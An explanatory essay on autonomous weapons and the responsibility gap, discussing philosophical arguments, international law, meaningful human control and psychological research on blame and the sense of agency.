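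A longer search risks more false matches because more vehicles arrive. If six new lookalikes an hour drive into the small area, a ten-minute search covers three vehicles and yields 0.15 expected false matches, while a two-hour search covers 14 and yields 0.7. Circling also gives the software repeated looks at the same lorry from new angles, and it could make a mistake on each one. If the looks were independent, ten of them at 5% each would give a 40% chance of at least one false match. In practice the looks resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

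On the figures in the table, a short search of a small area will find nothing nearly four times in five. The drone's next action therefore matters a good deal, and the attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 suggest how dangerous it can be. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026) retells a Financial Times report in which Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, described how Russian drones behave after jamming. He said that their standard program keeps them looking for a target until they run out of fuel, and that another has them strike anywhere. The standard program puts almost no limit on the area or duration of a search over a city of apartment blocks.

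Lee thinks that the recognition software still produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without a person involved. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) also reports this concern about errors. Lee expects Russia to build more such drones in 2027. Ukrainian jamming can increase the danger to people on the ground. It can throw a drone off its target, but Beskrestnov says in Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (2026) that it can't redirect the drone or bring it down. Bringing one down takes missiles, and Ukraine has to import the ones that work.

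## Who is responsible when no human chose the target

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search four square kilometres for military trucks over the next twenty minutes. Its software matches an ambulance to the profile of a truck, and the munition strikes it, killing the driver, a nurse and a patient. The commander chose the area, the time and the type of vehicle, but no one chose to attack the ambulance.

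If a soldier had fired at the ambulance, investigators would ask what the soldier saw and intended. But the munition had no intentions, and the people behind it intended to destroy something else. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case where it seems someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame. One well-known argument is that armies should not use such weapons at all because of these gaps.

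### The argument step by step

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, recount, he saw a dilemma. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and people lose both when a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, so society must give up either the machines or human responsibility for what they do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar worry into an argument about war. Combined, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

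1. A person is to blame for a harm only if he or she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The programmers of a weapon that selects its own targets cannot foresee or control what it will attack.
3. Neither can the commander who launches it.
4. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
5. So when such a weapon wrongly kills someone, nobody is to blame.
6. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
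7. So armies may not use weapons that select their own targets.

The conclusion follows only if "responsible" in step 6 means the same as "to blame" in step 5, and that is doubtful.

Few people dispute that blame requires foresight and control, but foresight can be more or less specific. People blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian because he could foresee that he might hit someone, even though he could not foresee whom. If blame required foresight of the particular victim, he would have an excuse, and so would every gunner who fires at a target out of sight.

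### The machine and its programmers

Sparrow argues that we can't hold a machine morally responsible if we can't punish it. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit target for praise or blame, and so for reward or punishment. An army could lock up, damage or destroy a robot, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity or remorse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for building it. This step of the argument seems to hold for present weapons, since the munition that hit the ambulance was not punished when it destroyed itself in the strike.

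Sparrow's claim that programmers are not responsible is weaker, as he partly accepts. He thinks they can fairly be blamed if they were negligent. If they knew that the army fights in towns and still trained the software without any pictures of ambulances, they share the blame. But if they warned the army that the software confuses ambulances with trucks, the army took on the risk by using the weapon anyway. His more important reason for excusing programmers is that an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents, whom nobody blames for what their grown children do.

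The comparison fits a machine that develops its own aims, but a classifier whose settings stay fixed after training doesn't do that. Its programmers can't predict which image it will misread next, but they can measure how often it misreads images of a given kind, and they are to blame if they failed to do so.

In practice, several people may each bear a small part of the fault. One person labelled the pictures, another set the threshold and a third accepted a short test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this "problem of many hands" is older than AI, since companies and bureaucracies have long caused harms that seem to be no single member's fault.

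### What the commander knew

Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for what the weapons that existed when he wrote do, just as an officer is responsible for artillery shells that land off target. But he argues that once a more autonomous weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, so punishing the commander becomes unfair.

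He imagines a weapon independent enough to act for its own reasons. In his example, an aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps to frighten others or to avenge robots the enemy has destroyed. The munition in the ambulance case had no such reasons. It compared sensor readings with a profile. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and claims that his whole argument assumes an incoherent picture of the weapon.

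For a weapon that only matches profiles, the verdict on the commander depends mostly on what the commander knew:

| What the commander knew | Who is to blame | Has the commander committed a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tests in similar terrain showed that the software rejects ambulances, and the hospital had said that none would be on the road | Probably nobody | No |
| A test report warned that the software takes ambulances for trucks, but the commander had not read it | The commander, for carelessness | Probably not |
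| The manufacturer had hidden that report | The manufacturer | No |
| The commander had read the report, knew that ambulances used the road and launched anyway | The commander, for recklessness | Disputed |
| Nobody had tested the weapon in such terrain, and the commander knew it | The commander, for using an unpredictable weapon | Disputed |
| The commander wanted to hit ambulances and chose a profile that they would fit | The commander, for killing on purpose | Yes |

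The victims and the explosion are the same in every row, but nobody is to blame only in the first, which resembles a freak gust carrying a shell into a house.

The row about the untested weapon contains the best reply to Matthias, who treated unpredictability as an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be blamed for consciously deciding to use an unpredictable system if it then unlawfully kills civilians.

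Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports them. He says children are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear responsibility themselves, and that future robots may be in the same position. Yet people still blame the adults who send children to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. It was wrong to give life-and-death decisions to people who could not be held responsible for them.

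This reply leaves some hard cases, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and someone has to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable. A commander who orders a search so wide that a false match is almost certain can hardly claim not to have foreseen one. If the area is small and a false match is unlikely but possible, whether the launch is reckless depends on what the trucks are carrying and what else the army could have used.

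Luck also makes blame harder to assign. Two commanders may launch the same type of untested weapon over similar roads, and only one of the weapons may hit an ambulance, killing three people. Both commanders made the same bad choice, so it is unclear whether the one whose weapon hit the ambulance is to blame for the deaths or only for taking the same risk as the other.

A commander may also rely on good tests that have gone out of date without anyone noticing, because the season has changed or the enemy has repainted its trucks. This commander is neither careless nor aware of a danger. If something like Matthias's responsibility gap exists for today's weapons, it is probably in cases like this, and it lasts only until the army learns of the problem.

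### Must someone be to blame?

Sparrow gives two reasons why someone must be responsible for killing in war. The first is respect, because an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is that courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit.

He objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them. He accepts that sometimes no one will be responsible for an accident in war. His argument therefore succeeds only if the top row of the table is the normal result of using autonomous weapons. That seems unlikely for a munition with known weaknesses on a short search, and much more likely for a weapon that continues to learn after launch.

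Other philosophers think that even frequent gaps can be acceptable. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous systems to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame, as long as engineers have kept the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also don't want experts alone to decide this, and note that courts have moved away from letting doctors alone define medical negligence.

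The comparison with bridges also understates the problem, because the people who risk a collapse are mostly those who want to cross. The ambulance crew gained nothing from the munition and had no say in how carefully the army tested it.

A more promising way out is to separate blame from answerability. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a "strict moral answerability" that holds regardless of fault. The paper is about software assistants, but the idea also applies to weapons. People who set the rules for a system in advance owe an explanation of what it does, simply because they had the chance to take precautions. Even in the top row, the commander would have to face the nurse's family and explain why the launch seemed justified. This meets much of Sparrow's demand for respect without pretending that the commander did wrong. The ambulance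 case can therefore satisfy step 6 if the step requires only someone who must answer. Requiring someone to punish would set a standard that war has never met, with or without autonomous weapons.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) model the gap mathematically for groups of people and AI agents. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals: nobody is responsible for what they did not help cause, nobody is responsible beyond what they could predict, at least one agent has a substantial share, and all the responsibility is assigned. They prove, within their model, that no division can meet all four conditions once the AI agents' autonomy passes a threshold and people and AI agents influence each other in a loop.

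The ambulance case has no such loop, because the commander receives no feedback between launch and strike. An officer who works all day with recommendation software is closer to the model. Even then, one can drop the condition that every share of responsibility be assigned, as people do when they call a death an accident.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and the ambulance case can leave a gap in each.

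*Culpability* is blame for wrongdoing, and it is missing in the top row of the table. *Moral accountability* is a person's duty to explain their actions to others. The commander can explain why the launch seemed right, but perhaps not why the software classified an ambulance as a truck. An engineer might find out from the sensor data if the munition transmitted any before it exploded, but a drone that flies without a radio link can't transmit data, so only wreckage is left to examine.

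*Public accountability* is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body, such as a parliament, that can question them and impose consequences. It fails if the ministry keeps its inquiry secret or the manufacturer refuses to disclose how the software works. This can also happen when the weapon is not autonomous, as with the Pentagon's unreleased report on the Minab strike.

*Active responsibility* is the duty to notice what could go wrong and prevent it before any harm occurs. It fails when people don't see the duty as theirs or lack the means to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the law well but use a new AI weapon unlawfully because their training was inadequate or they could not resist pressure from superiors. Minab is another example, because some of the staff and the software's maker apparently each thought checking old records was someone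 else's job.

Closing one of these gaps may do little to close the others. For example, a court could convict the commander while the army kept using the same software. The army could also publish a complete explanation of the error without finding anyone at fault.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. The ambulance case partly supports this second argument, since artillery would raise the same hard questions about luck and risk. But an autonomous weapon also raises the question of why it selected one vehicle over another, which artillery does not.

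### What courts can and cannot reach

Courts need more than moral blame to convict someone. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilians or against medical vehicles that carry the protective emblem. A commander who was aiming at trucks did not intend such an attack. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, although military law may punish it as neglect of duty.

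It is disputed whether recklessness is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter and requires awareness that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor might also call the launch an indiscriminate attack, as United Nations investigators did with the Minab strike. The case of the operators who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is simpler, because a court would first ask why they had chosen a petrol station, whatever the software then picked.

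The doctrine of *command responsibility* fits autonomous weapons badly. It makes commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about those crimes and failed to act. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the commander who uses it has not failed to prevent one. The doctrine would apply more easily to a general who knew that this commander kept deliberately using munitions to attack ambulances and let it continue.

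*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a further obstacle to holding commanders responsible, in its discussion of cyber weapons. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in Bosnia, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. They required that information actually available to the commander had put him on notice of offences, and knowing what a system *could* do does not meet that standard. The Rome Statute's wording, "should have known", is broader, but a weapon that acts at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm.

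*State responsibility* is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A state is responsible for what its own armed forces do. Malik and colleagues explain that it makes no difference who or what carried out the attack, so a government cannot excuse itself by blaming the software. A demanding test of how closely the state controlled an operation applies to outside groups such as militias, not to its own army. But the attack must still have broken a rule, and it may not have if the commander took every feasible precaution. State responsibility also mainly settles matters between governments, and Malik and colleagues note that a state can meet its international obligations while telling its own parliament nothing.

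The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed building on state responsibility with *war torts*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual had the intent required for a criminal conviction. The families in the ambulance case could receive compensation without proving what the commander was thinking, and the state would have a financial reason to test its weapons properly.

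Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's doubts about liability schemes for AI in general also apply here. Knowing who pays does not settle who was responsible. A rich defendant may treat payments as a running cost, and a reckless launch that hits nobody requires no payment. Crootof's proposal would probably help victims more than it would change how a wealthy army behaves.

### Control that leaves someone responsible

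All these remedies apply after people have been killed. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control that would prevent such gaps. It has two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. By Baum and colleagues' test, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A red cross on the roof is a reason not to attack. A munition that measures only heat and shape will strike with or without the cross, so it does not track that reason. But "the system" includes people and procedures. If officers get the hospital's schedule each morning and keep munitions off the road while ambulances use it, the system as a whole tracks the reason even though the munition can't.

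The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do and recognises that they may have to answer for the action. Suppose an engineer knows that the software confuses ambulances with trucks but not that it will be used near a hospital, while the commander knows about the hospital but not about the software's error. Nobody knows enough about both the weapon and the place to recognise the danger, so the condition fails even though a named officer signed the order.

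Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks this condition is too strict. A thermostat's owner controls it even though it tracks no moral reasons. The law doesn't require a grenade to reason either, and soldiers who throw one into a building have to judge beforehand whether using grenades there is acceptable.

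According to Wood, commanders can keep control of a weapon that nobody supervises if, before launch, they limit what it can do. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. The commander can also require matching readings from several sensors before it strikes, or load a list of markings it must never attack. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control requires a person only in the policy loop. He holds the commander responsible if the weapon hits a bulldozer, because the commander knew of that risk and accepted it.

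This reply is strong and explains most rows of the table. It also shows why having a person in the firing loop doesn't guarantee human control over the decision. Wood considers recommendation software potentially more dangerous than autonomous weapons, because an officer who simply defers to it has handed over the decision while appearing to make it. Sparrow raised a similar problem in 2007 when he asked whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down an aircraft that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile.

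Wood's argument depends on the commander knowing the weapon's weaknesses well enough to plan around them. He excludes weapons that learn in the field and assumes states act in good faith. Limits set at noon also cannot account for an ambulance that sets out ten minutes later, so the commander accepts that risk on behalf of the people inside.

His idea of control is also very broad. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but uses it with gross negligence. By that standard, even the reckless commander in the table has meaningful control. This preserves responsibility, but one can then infer almost nothing about whether an attack was acceptable from the fact that a human was in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the phrase to rule out bad attacks. The two positions may be closer than they look, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later allowed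 that some systems could meet the conditions without human supervision, though typically not on today's battlefields.

### Naming someone in advance

Armies already use the chain of command to decide who is responsible for what, and Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that it can solve Sparrow's problem. Responsibility for the ambulance might fall partly on the commander, partly on the officer who accepted a weak test and partly on whoever approved such searches near a hospital. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), supports this by listing responsibility and accountability among the things a commander has. In many Western armies, commanders set a goal and let subordinates choose the method, so commanders are used to answering for choices they did not make.

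A sergeant can ask what an order means, object to it and stand trial for what he does. When a munition takes the sergeant's place, his share of the blame either passes to the commander or falls on nobody. Dividing responsibility among many officers can also leave each with so little that none of them faces consequences.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, including things he or she could not control. Because the person agreed to it, this partly answers Sparrow's complaint that punishing the commander is unfair. Victims' families would know who was responsible, and a general whose career depended on the weapon would have good reason to ask how it performs near hospitals.

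Still, volunteering doesn't make someone guilty, and a criminal court could not convict the general for a signature alone. If the worst consequence is the general's resignation, a government may be willing to accept it. The proposal also depends on the signer having enough power to refuse. If the duty to sign is passed down to a captain who has no say over the software, the captain becomes what researchers call a *moral crumple zone*, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

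## How automation changes people's sense of responsibility and the blame they receive

Researchers can try to measure how responsible people feel and whom others blame. Automation could change both without changing who is at fault. A captain who signs for software that he or she cannot change may be blamed unfairly, and a reckless commander may deserve blame but feel that the software made the mistake. Someone who doesn't feel responsible for a strike has less reason to check it, and an army that blames the wrong person may leave the real problem in place.

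### Orders and the sense of agency

Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel, but people tend to claim good results and disown bad ones, so psychologists also use an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, they judge the gap between the two to be shorter than when their finger moves involuntarily. Psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects.

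Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, used this measure with Belgian soldiers and civilians. Participants worked in pairs and swapped roles halfway through. One could press a key that earned money by giving the other a painful electric shock, or a second key that gave no shock. In some rounds the person pressing chose freely, and in others an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each press after 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, and the person who had pressed the key estimated the delay.

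The 39 civilian students gave longer time estimates under orders, which suggests that they felt less that their actions were their own. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of about 0.6). If the size of the effect follows a bell curve across people, about 73% of them would show it. In an earlier experiment with an effect of similar size, estimates averaged 367 milliseconds for free choices and 426 under orders.

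The 38 first-year officer cadets showed no reliable difference between choosing freely and following orders. They gave fairly long estimates even when they chose freely, so on this measure, making their own decisions felt much like obeying. It made no difference whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. The senior cadets' results resembled those of the civilians. They had a stronger sense of agency than the privates when they chose freely, but not when they followed orders. Caspar and colleagues suggest that training officers to answer for their actions may restore the sense of agency that military life reduces.

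The evidence for this is thin, though it would be good news for armies. The studies compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training. The first-year cadets in the first study had only just arrived, so military life had had little time to change them. No trait measured by the personality questionnaires explained the result. However, cadets who stayed in the army had a lower sense of agency than those who left, so the army may partly be retaining people with a low sense of agency rather than making them that way.

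Giving orders, like following them, may weaken people's sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?*, people who ordered someone else to deliver a shock had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and pressed the key themselves. A chain of command could therefore leave both the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out feeling less responsible for the shock.

None of this shows how a soldier would behave in combat. The people receiving the shocks had agreed to them, and the orders came from a person in the room, not from software. Almost nobody disobeyed, so Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse an unlawful order. The relationship may not be simple, since *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders,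 even when they did so to help someone.

### Advice from software

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports the experiment closest to targeting. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI adviser, and with a cautious one. In the morally difficult rounds, the advice influenced their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them.

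On the indirect measure, however, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult rounds. The two findings are compatible because one compares rounds with and without AI, while the other compares hard rounds with easier ones. But they show that "feeling responsible" involves more than one quantity. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found a similar split. People reported less control when they obeyed orders, whatever the outcome, but the effect on the indirect measure depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

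In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants whose AI adviser gave reasons treated it as a guide to the correct answer and did not feel that they had given up their agency by following it. Some participants who worked with an AI dismissed its authority altogether, and one said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." These accounts are only partly reassuring, because an officer can feel fully in charge while approving a wrong recommendation.

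Software design may also affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a civilian study of people who oversee AI, participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. According to the paper, restricting overseers' options can make a system safer and more accurate but may undermine their responsibility. A targeting interface that blocks every strike near a hospital would probably save lives, but it might also lead officers to see any strike it allows as someone else's decision.

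Such feelings may also change what people do, but this is harder to establish. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* had people divide money with a recipient and let them involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, even though generous people were more likely to involve it. This makes it less likely that the AI simply attracted people who wanted to keep more money, and it fits the paper's view that the AI made people feel less guilty about being selfish. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports 13 experiments in which more than 8,000 participants behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. Afterwards, many wanted to go back to doing the tasks themselves. Cheating over small sums is very different from approving a strike on weak evidence, but both become easier if the machine seems responsible for the act.

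### The moral buffer

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, recounts a warning about decision-support software that Mary Cummings, a researcher on how people work with automated systems, gave well before the current AI boom. Cummings thought that people tend to see an automated system as an agent with a will of its own, and that the system then becomes a "moral buffer" that lets them distance themselves ethically from their own actions.

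For the officer with the ammunition truck, the moral buffer might be a dot on a map, a score and a "confirm" button. The software has already labelled the truck and matched a weapon to it, so pressing the button can feel like completing a form. Automation bias would lead the officer to believe the label too readily, whereas a moral buffer might let the officer doubt the label and confirm it anyway, because any mistake would seem to be the software's.

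Cadets reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them, which is decent evidence that automation can reduce people's sense of responsibility. Their answers don't show how large the effect would be in an officer who knows the deaths are real.

### The argument about systematic killing

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines would commit fewer atrocities because they feel no rage, fear or hatred. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that much of history's worst violence was carried out without much emotion, by officials who sorted people into categories and divided the work of killing them into small tasks. In their view, autonomous weapons favour this kind of systematic killing and so weaken restraint.

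The argument draws on the work of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied how people come to take part in massacres and identified three processes. *Authorization* means that someone with authority approves the violence, so those who carry it out stop judging it for themselves. *Routinization* turns the violence into a series of technical tasks and removes the moments when moral questions might arise. *Dehumanization* strips the victims of their standing as people, and it can also reduce the perpetrators to parts of a process.

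Renic and Schwarz find that soldiers defer to autonomous weapons, which seem neutral and cleverer than the soldiers themselves. Renic and Schwarz also find that programmers, testers and operators each do a small part of the job, and that the software treats the person it targets as a pattern in data, with no chance to explain or plead.

During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which gave soldiers a reason to count almost any Vietnamese person as an enemy. In the American drone programme, officials first justified strikes as attacks on terrorist leaders, but the standards slipped as killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

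Renic and Schwarz explicitly do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. A harder problem for their argument is that people did the killing in all of these cases, without weapons that select their own targets. The history shows that organisations can kill coldly without such weapons, but it can't show that the weapons make this more likely. The officers' account of Lavender, which describes scores, shouting for more names and 20-second reviews, fits the argument very well, but there too a person approved each target.

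The argument also applies much better to a munition that searches a town for "fighters" than to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun doesn't classify people. An army that launched hundreds of these munitions a day would make killing routine in just the way Kelman described. But rules can also make restraint routine, for example by requiring a search for nearby schools before every launch. Renic and Schwarz themselves accept that the laws of war are valuable because individual judgement so often fails.

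### Operators who feel responsible anyway

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, US Navy officer Alexander (2025) doubts that soldiers will become so detached. He also rejects the more hopeful claim that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers the guilt of killing. He expects some operators to suffer *moral injury*, lasting damage to the conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

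Alexander argues that operators become morally involved with their machines. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some that were destroyed, and asked for damaged ones to be returned with their original parts repaired. In rare cases, soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot. Alexander also borrows from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought of a person and a tool as acting as one unit. A Marine who fires a rifle can't control the bullet once it leaves the barrel, but still feels responsible for whom it hits.

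Alexander's most convincing example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has done nothing wrong kills a child who runs into the road. Everyone tells the driver that it wasn't his fault, but he feels terrible, and people would think less of him if he didn't. The commander in the ambulance case could feel the same way, even after good tests and a careful launch. Whether the commander felt this way wouldn't prove guilt or innocence.

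No data yet exist on the operators of autonomous weapons, so Alexander relies on the crews of remotely piloted drones. He cites an American study that found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Another paper reports that studies have consistently found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. A former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where many drone crews work, said of the target that "it's not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away".

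Distance alone doesn't protect people from distress. But a drone crew may watch a man for days, choose when to kill him and then see the aftermath. Someone who launches a munition with no radio link sees none of this and may never learn whom it killed. The evidence from drone crews therefore applies best to autonomous weapons that send back pictures.

The two arguments are also less opposed than they look. In a note, Renic and Schwarz say that dehumanization in the drone programme happened mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe drone strikes as intimate and psychologically straining. Crews can suffer over particular deaths while the people at headquarters who set targeting standards think in totals. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on teams of soldiers and AI, likewise lists both detachment from responsibility and moral injury among the ways a bad pairing with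 AI can ruin good soldiers. It suggests that armies monitor for such harm with workplace health and safety methods.

Distress over a strike can't replace control over it. The distress usually comes afterward, when it can't help the victims, and it may fall on someone who had no way to prevent the deaths. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler still sees some value in it, because the burden of killing has historically held soldiers back. If he is right, a weapon that removed all guilt would also remove a reason to be careful.

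### Whom others blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Even an operator who did something wrong can take blame that the system's designers should share. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, although the company had built a system that required one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did the driving. She deserved some of the blame, but the prosecutors left the design of her job out of the case.

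Targeting software creates similar jobs. An officer who approves hundreds of files a day has their own name on each one, but the files don't name the people who set the threshold, cut the review staff or demanded more targets. Filler uses the term "moral car washing" for the way senior leaders can dilute their own accountability and push it down to operators by saying that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence.

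Militaries can also place blame higher up the chain of command. Filler points out that under US Navy rules, a captain is responsible and loses her command if her crew negligently causes a collision, even while she is asleep. It is less certain that such a rule would be enforced when the failure involves secret software and a politically important war.

Experiments on how the public assigns blame for AI mostly concern civilian decisions. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same task. They assigned humans more responsibility for present and future duties, but expected both humans and AI to justify their decisions.

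*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when a decision-maker followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. Whether the adviser was human explained well under 1% of the variation in the scores. If this held in war, an officer who followed bad advice from software would escape almost as much blame as one who followed bad advice from a human analyst.

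This result may not hold in war, where victims' families, voters and courts-martial judge very different things from selfish choices in an experiment. It is still largely a guess how people would divide blame for the ambulance among the operator, the commander, the manufacturer and the munition. People who want to shift blame onto a machine could benefit from the willingness of many people to blame one, which the civilian results suggest.

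### What the public supports

More is known about which uses of military AI people support. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about six uses, one lethal and one non-lethal at each of three levels of autonomy. The AI only supported human decisions, acted with a human in the loop or acted autonomously.

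Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Yet people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions did not broadly oppose the other uses. Belief that AI is generally beneficial best predicted support across all six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it.

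The survey took place in January 2026, before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and opinions may have changed since. It also measured support, so it can't show whom people would blame after a failure. If its pattern has lasted, armies will face the most public resistance over weapons that openly select their own targets, and less over software that recommends targets to a hurried officer, even though using that software may involve hardly more human judgement.

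### When people say that the machine decided

News reports and officials often describe software as if it had made a choice. Each sentence on the left could appear in a headline, and the one on the right describes the same reported events through what people did:

| The machine as the decider | The people behind it |
|---|---|
| The drone chose a propane tank | Operators launched a drone at a petrol station after developers had trained its software to recognise propane tanks |
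| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Officers set the score above which the army treated someone as a suspected militant |
| Maven recommended a school | Staff loaded an outdated record, and commanders approved the target without anyone checking what the building was now |

Erskine argues that the wording on the left encourages a mistake. A moral agent can reflect on its reasons for acting and change course because of them, which current machines can't do. Soldiers and governments who treat a machine as a moral agent may think that it shares their responsibility. Suppose an officer privately assigns 60% of the responsibility for a strike to herself and 40% to the software. Because the software can't be responsible, nobody takes responsibility for that 40%. Erskine adds that even when people act together, each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as the group grows. She thinks better tools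 should raise what others expect of a soldier, because the soldier can now find out more before firing.

She suggests that designers make a system's limits visible, avoid humanlike features and remind operators of their own part. Her example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun that needs a person to enter a password and authorise each shot. Before it fires, it broadcasts a warning in Korean: "Turn back, or we'll shoot!" The "we" includes the operator, though the manufacturer may not have meant it as a reminder. An operator who hears the phrase every day could also stop noticing it.

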